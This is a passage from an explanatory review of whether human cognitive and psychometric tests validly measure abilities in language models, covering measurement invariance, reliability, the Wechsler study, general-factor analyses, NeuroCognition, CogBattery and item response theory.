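Here *x* is the score on the item, *θ* is the person's ability, *λ* is how strongly the item depends on that ability, *a* is a constant that reflects how easy the item is, and *e* is random error. A test has measurement invariance if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, which requires *a* and *λ* to be the same for both.

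Suppose a picture puzzle requires the same reasoning from people and models, but models often misread the picture. Then *a* is lower for models, and a model that reasons as well as a person will score lower than that person. The puzzle can still show which of two models reasons better if *λ* is the same for models as for people, but not if *λ* is close to zero for models.

Similar average scores aren't evidence of invariance. Personality questionnaires often ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for some of them, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards extraversion. If half the statements are reversed, a program that always answers 5 gets an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues report that human averages in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program's average would fall within the human range.

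In practice, a researcher would want several kinds of evidence:

| Check | What the researcher does | Result that would count against the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Gives the same models reworded or repeated items | Scores depend heavily on the wording or the run |
| Agreement | Compares two different tests of one ability | Models that do well on one do no better on the other |
| Separation | Compares the test with tests of other abilities | It correlates just as strongly with those |
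| Prediction | Compares scores with performance elsewhere | The scores predict nothing of interest |
| Same structure | Compares the correlations among tests in people and in models | Tests go together in people but not in models |

Most of these checks need many test-takers, and it isn't obvious what counts as many when they are models. Some researchers test dozens of models. Others give one model many personas and treat the results as a population, but differences between the roles a model plays aren't the same as differences between individuals. Ye and colleagues find that researchers have done much more of this validation for personality tests than for ability tests.

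### How reliable tests have to be

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between test-takers and not from chance. It limits how strongly two tests can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, one can't expect them to correlate above √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72, even if both measure exactly the same ability. An observed correlation of 0.65 therefore implies a true correlation of 0.65/0.72, or about 0.90. A researcher who ignored reliability could wrongly conclude that the tests measure different things.

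The formula assumes that the chance errors in the two tests are unrelated. If both tests are multiple-choice and some models tend to choose option A, that tendency can affect scores on both and raise the correlation.

CogBattery, Hou and colleagues' test of 54 open models, used two measures of how well a model can tell when its answers are right, and the two disagreed. The score is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, so guessing yields 0.5. People scored 0.71, and the models' stated confidence scored 0.57. For 41 of the models, the team could also measure confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, which scored 0.76. Within a model, the two measures were only weakly correlated (typically 0.16). Depending on the measure, a researcher would conclude that models are worse than people at judging their own accuracy,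 or slightly better.

A third measure, in which the models bet one or two sweets on each answer, was even worse. Of the 54 models, 37 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B always bet one sweet, although it was right 87% of the time. The team then labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, so their bets measured a preference for a label.

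### The Wechsler comparison

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and compared the scores with the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

| Index | Examples of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Defining words, saying how two things are alike | Eight of ten models at or above the 98th percentile |
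| Working memory | Reordering digits and letters, mental arithmetic | Nine of ten at or above the 99.5th |
| Perceptual reasoning | Completing visual patterns, finding what is missing from a picture | All six models tested at or below the 10th, five of them below the 1st |

These models are long out of date, and the low scores on images were already rising. Claude 3 Opus scored at the 0.1st percentile on visual patterns, while its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at the 25th. The study is now more useful as an example of what happens when a test made for people is given to a model.

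The team had to turn spoken questions into written prompts. The digits to be remembered stayed in the prompt, so the high working-memory scores are not evidence of an unusually good memory. The team also left out the speed tests, so it couldn't calculate an overall IQ. It kept instructions such as "Listen", and some models replied that they couldn't hear.

Even the parts of the test that needed few changes could give misleading scores. Gemini Nano, a small model for phones, scored at the 23rd percentile on verbal comprehension, an index that combines three tests. That score doesn't reflect its result on any of them, since it was at the 99.9th percentile on general knowledge, the 2nd on vocabulary and the 0.1st on saying how two things are alike. Combining the tests makes sense for people because someone who does well on one usually does fairly well on the others. Only about 1% of people have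 a gap as large as Nano's between their general knowledge and their average on the three tests.

### A general factor across models

In people, almost all tests of mental ability correlate with one another, typically at 0.45 to 0.50. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, tends to be better than average at puzzles and at remembering digits. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain these correlations. One general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

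In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in 591 models' scores on 12 tests that they assembled from existing benchmarks. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

Better reliability explains only part of why test scores correlate more strongly in models than in people. The typical reliability of the models' tests was 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for human intelligence tests in practice. Correcting for reliability raises the average correlation to about 0.75 in models and at most 0.67 in people. The models' tests were also more alike, since none involved images or spatial tasks. But even among verbal tests alone, the correlation in people is only 0.55 to 0.60.

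Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower abilities: reasoning about new problems, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading. Their statistical model of these four abilities failed, and they found only a combined factor for knowledge and reading. Some of their correlations show why:

| Pair of tests | Abilities they were meant to measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and elementary maths | Both reasoning | 0.45 |
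| HellaSwag and WinoGrande | Reasoning and reading | 0.95 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and WinoGrande is the successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge. Correcting for reliability changes the correlations only to 0.53 and 0.96. HellaSwag thus fails the checks for both agreement and separation, because it correlates much more strongly with a test of a supposedly different ability than with another test of the same ability.

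A general factor across models is also weaker evidence of a general ability than it may seem. Among children aged three to fifteen, scores on a vocabulary test and a long-jump test would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Models vary at least as much in size and training as these children do in age. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skills that models acquired by training on similar material.

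### NeuroCognition

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and offer NeuroCognition, a set of three adapted psychological tests, to measure more specific abilities.

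One is a version of Raven's matrices, with either shapes or strings of characters in the grid. Another is the card-sorting test with its hidden, changing rule. In the third, called spatial working memory, the participant opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time the token turns up, it moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The score is:

(tokens found / tokens hidden) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

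Avoidable errors include reopening a box that the participant has just found empty. A participant who finds all eight tokens in 40 valid guesses, including four avoidable errors, scores 0.90.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave the models a record of all their previous moves, because a model has no memory between turns except the text in its prompt. Eleven people did the box task with and without this record, and it raised their average score from 0.90 to 0.98. The task had been hard for them mostly because they had to remember their earlier moves. The adapted version removes this demand, but Haznitrama and colleagues argue that it still tests whether a model can use and update information. That may be true, but a model's score on it shouldn't be called working memory without an explanation.

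They conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to use the information they already have. But GPT-5 may have had trouble reading the image, which would explain the results at least as well. It scored 0.63 when the boxes were shown only as an image, and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. If it had been bad at using information, the text should not have helped so much.

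The Raven's puzzles show a failure of measurement invariance. People got about 81% of the image puzzles right in an earlier study, but the nine who tried each text version averaged 43% or 44%. The models generally did better on text than on images. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure the same reasoning ability because that ability doesn't depend on the format. Even if they are right about the ability, the puzzles also require other skills, which evidently differ between people and models. A model could therefore beat most people on the text version and lose to them on the image version without any change in how well it reasons. Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Heaven, raises a similar objection to the digit matrices that Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3. She argues that turning the pictures into numbers removes the visual part of the problem, so solving the matrices isn't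 the same as solving Raven's puzzles.

To find out what NeuroCognition measures, the team compared the scores with other tests:

| NeuroCognition score | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests | Average of 11 benchmarks | 0.86 |
| Raven's, images | ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles | 0.87 |
| Raven's, images | Average of 11 benchmarks | 0.09 |
| Box task, hard text version | Answering questions about a long passage | 0.43 |
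| Card sorting, hard text version | Switching between tasks | 0.24 |

In the two middle rows, the Raven's score is closely related to another test of visual reasoning and barely related to general performance, as one would hope. But the first correlation comes from only six models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. If the second comes from all ten models in the study, its interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. The last two rows compare tests that were meant to measure related abilities, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

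Haznitrama and colleagues welcome the correlation of 0.86 in the first row because it shows that the NeuroCognition tests predict general capability. However, the benchmark scores already predict general capability, so the more closely a new test follows them, the less it can add.

### Whether the psychological groupings hold in models

CogBattery is a more demanding test of whether psychological labels are useful for models. Its 13 tasks fall into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events or lists), social reasoning and metacognition. If these are real abilities in models, a model's score on one working-memory task should help predict its score on another, even after accounting for its general performance.

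Hou and colleagues left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general level on the other 12. Also using its average on the other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%, so the groups may not have helped. The team then tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychological grouping.

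The method could have detected groups like those found in people. In 97 of 100 simulations with human-like groups, the correct grouping ranked in the top 5%. The failure to find such groups in models is therefore evidence that they are absent, though only for these 13 text versions.

Repeating digits and matching letters to earlier ones are both working-memory tasks. Scores on the two had a correlation of 0.32 in a sample of 345 people but 0.08 in models. In another human sample, scores on repeating digits had a correlation of 0.06 with scores on the Stroop task, in which people name a colour while ignoring a word for a different colour. The correlation in models was 0.44. However, across the five tasks that the 345 people did, the difference between people and models in how the tasks grouped was not statistically significant.

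The models' scores shared a general dimension, which accounted for 39% of the variation and was strongly related to size (a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). When the team removed the effect of size, the largest shared dimension accounted for 27%. The studies used different models and methods, but 39% is well below the 66% and 75% that other researchers found with benchmarks. The psychological tasks may contain information that benchmarks don't, even if the way psychologists group the tasks is a poor guide to what that information is.

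### What cognitive tests add to benchmarks

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models two large benchmarks, a set of language games, and existing tests of 11 cognitive abilities. The games included Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words, and Wordle.

Games separated the models better than the benchmarks did. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had similar benchmark scores but performed very differently on several games. Scores on tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both benchmark and game scores. Scores on tests of working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with game scores, which suggests that these tests measure something useful in conversation that the benchmarks don't.

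Eight models are too few to rely on this contrast. The team used Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of models two tests rank in the same order. Eight models form 28 pairs. If there are no ties, the result is statistically significant when 23 pairs agree but not when 22 do. An ability could therefore correlate significantly with games but not with benchmarks because of a single pair. On average, about one of the 22 correlations tested would also reach significance by chance even if none of the relationships were real. Momentè and colleagues call their conclusions about social skills speculative.

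There is suggestive evidence that cognitive tests add something to ordinary benchmarks. Scores on the Raven's images have a near-zero correlation with the benchmark average, working memory is linked to games, and the general dimension is smaller in CogBattery. But NeuroCognition as a whole has a correlation of 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks, and the psychological groups did not improve predictions.

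A better study would test directly whether cognitive scores help to predict how well models do real work. A researcher could collect benchmark scores, cognitive scores and expert ratings of real work for several dozen models. They would use some model families to work out how the scores relate to the ratings, then predict the ratings of the other families, first from the benchmarks alone and then with the cognitive scores added. The cognitive tests would be worth running if adding them reduced the typical error from eight points to five. If the error only fell from 8.0 to 7.9, the tests would be of little use for choosing a model, though they could still help to explain its mistakes.

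### Tests designed for AI systems

The alternative is to write tests for AI systems from the start. One reason to do so, according to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is that developers who know what an intelligence test contains can work out the solution to its puzzles and program it into the system. The system then passes because of its developers' intelligence. Chollet recommends keeping what psychologists have learned about designing tests, but testing how well a system learns new skills rather than what it already knows.

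A test designed for models can still rest on assumptions about the human mind. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues present CogProbe, a suite designed for language models. It divides reasoning into five capabilities and 16 operations, such as splitting up a goal or recalling a fact. The division comes from ACT-R, a theory of how the human mind works, and Cui and colleagues treat the components as independent. The strong general factor in benchmark scores is a reason to doubt that they are independent in models, and CogBattery's results raise doubts about whether human categories fit models.

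Some of CogProbe's tasks avoid this problem because they make sense for any system that can ask questions. In one, the model sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule, proposes up to 20 more triplets, learns whether each one fits, and then states the rule. The score includes how many proposals the model needed. A researcher can interpret this score without assuming anything about human memory or which operations belong together.

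Researchers can also start from models' scores and look for the abilities that best explain them. Ye and colleagues report that such studies have found different sets of abilities, apparently because the results depend on which models and tests they include. Until different teams find the same abilities with different tests, abilities identified this way are no better established in models than the categories taken from research on people.

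New tests need the same checks as old ones. In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) examined a questionnaire that one AI model uses to rate another's answers on nine qualities, with six items for each. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether such items vary together, is close to 1 for a consistent scale. For handling complexity it was initially 0.008, so scores on the six items had almost no tendency to rise and fall together. Answers also lost points on the tool-use scale for not using tools when none were available.

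After several revisions, alpha was between 0.77 and 0.92 for all nine qualities. This is an improvement, but the same model rated all six items for each quality, so the ratings may agree only because they reflect one overall impression. Doleh and colleagues would need other evidence to show that the scales measure what their names suggest.

Giving up human tests also makes it harder to compare models with people. Ye and colleagues point to item response theory, a method that could in principle put both on one scale even if they answer different questions. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

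P(correct) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ again turns the result into a probability. Some items have to appear in both sets of questions to connect them, and these shared items need the same *a* and *b* for people and models. The text and image versions of Raven's puzzles would not work as shared items, because text is harder for people and images are harder for models. Without suitable shared items, a researcher can still rank models against models and people against people, but can't justify claiming, for example, that a model reasons better than 90% of adults.
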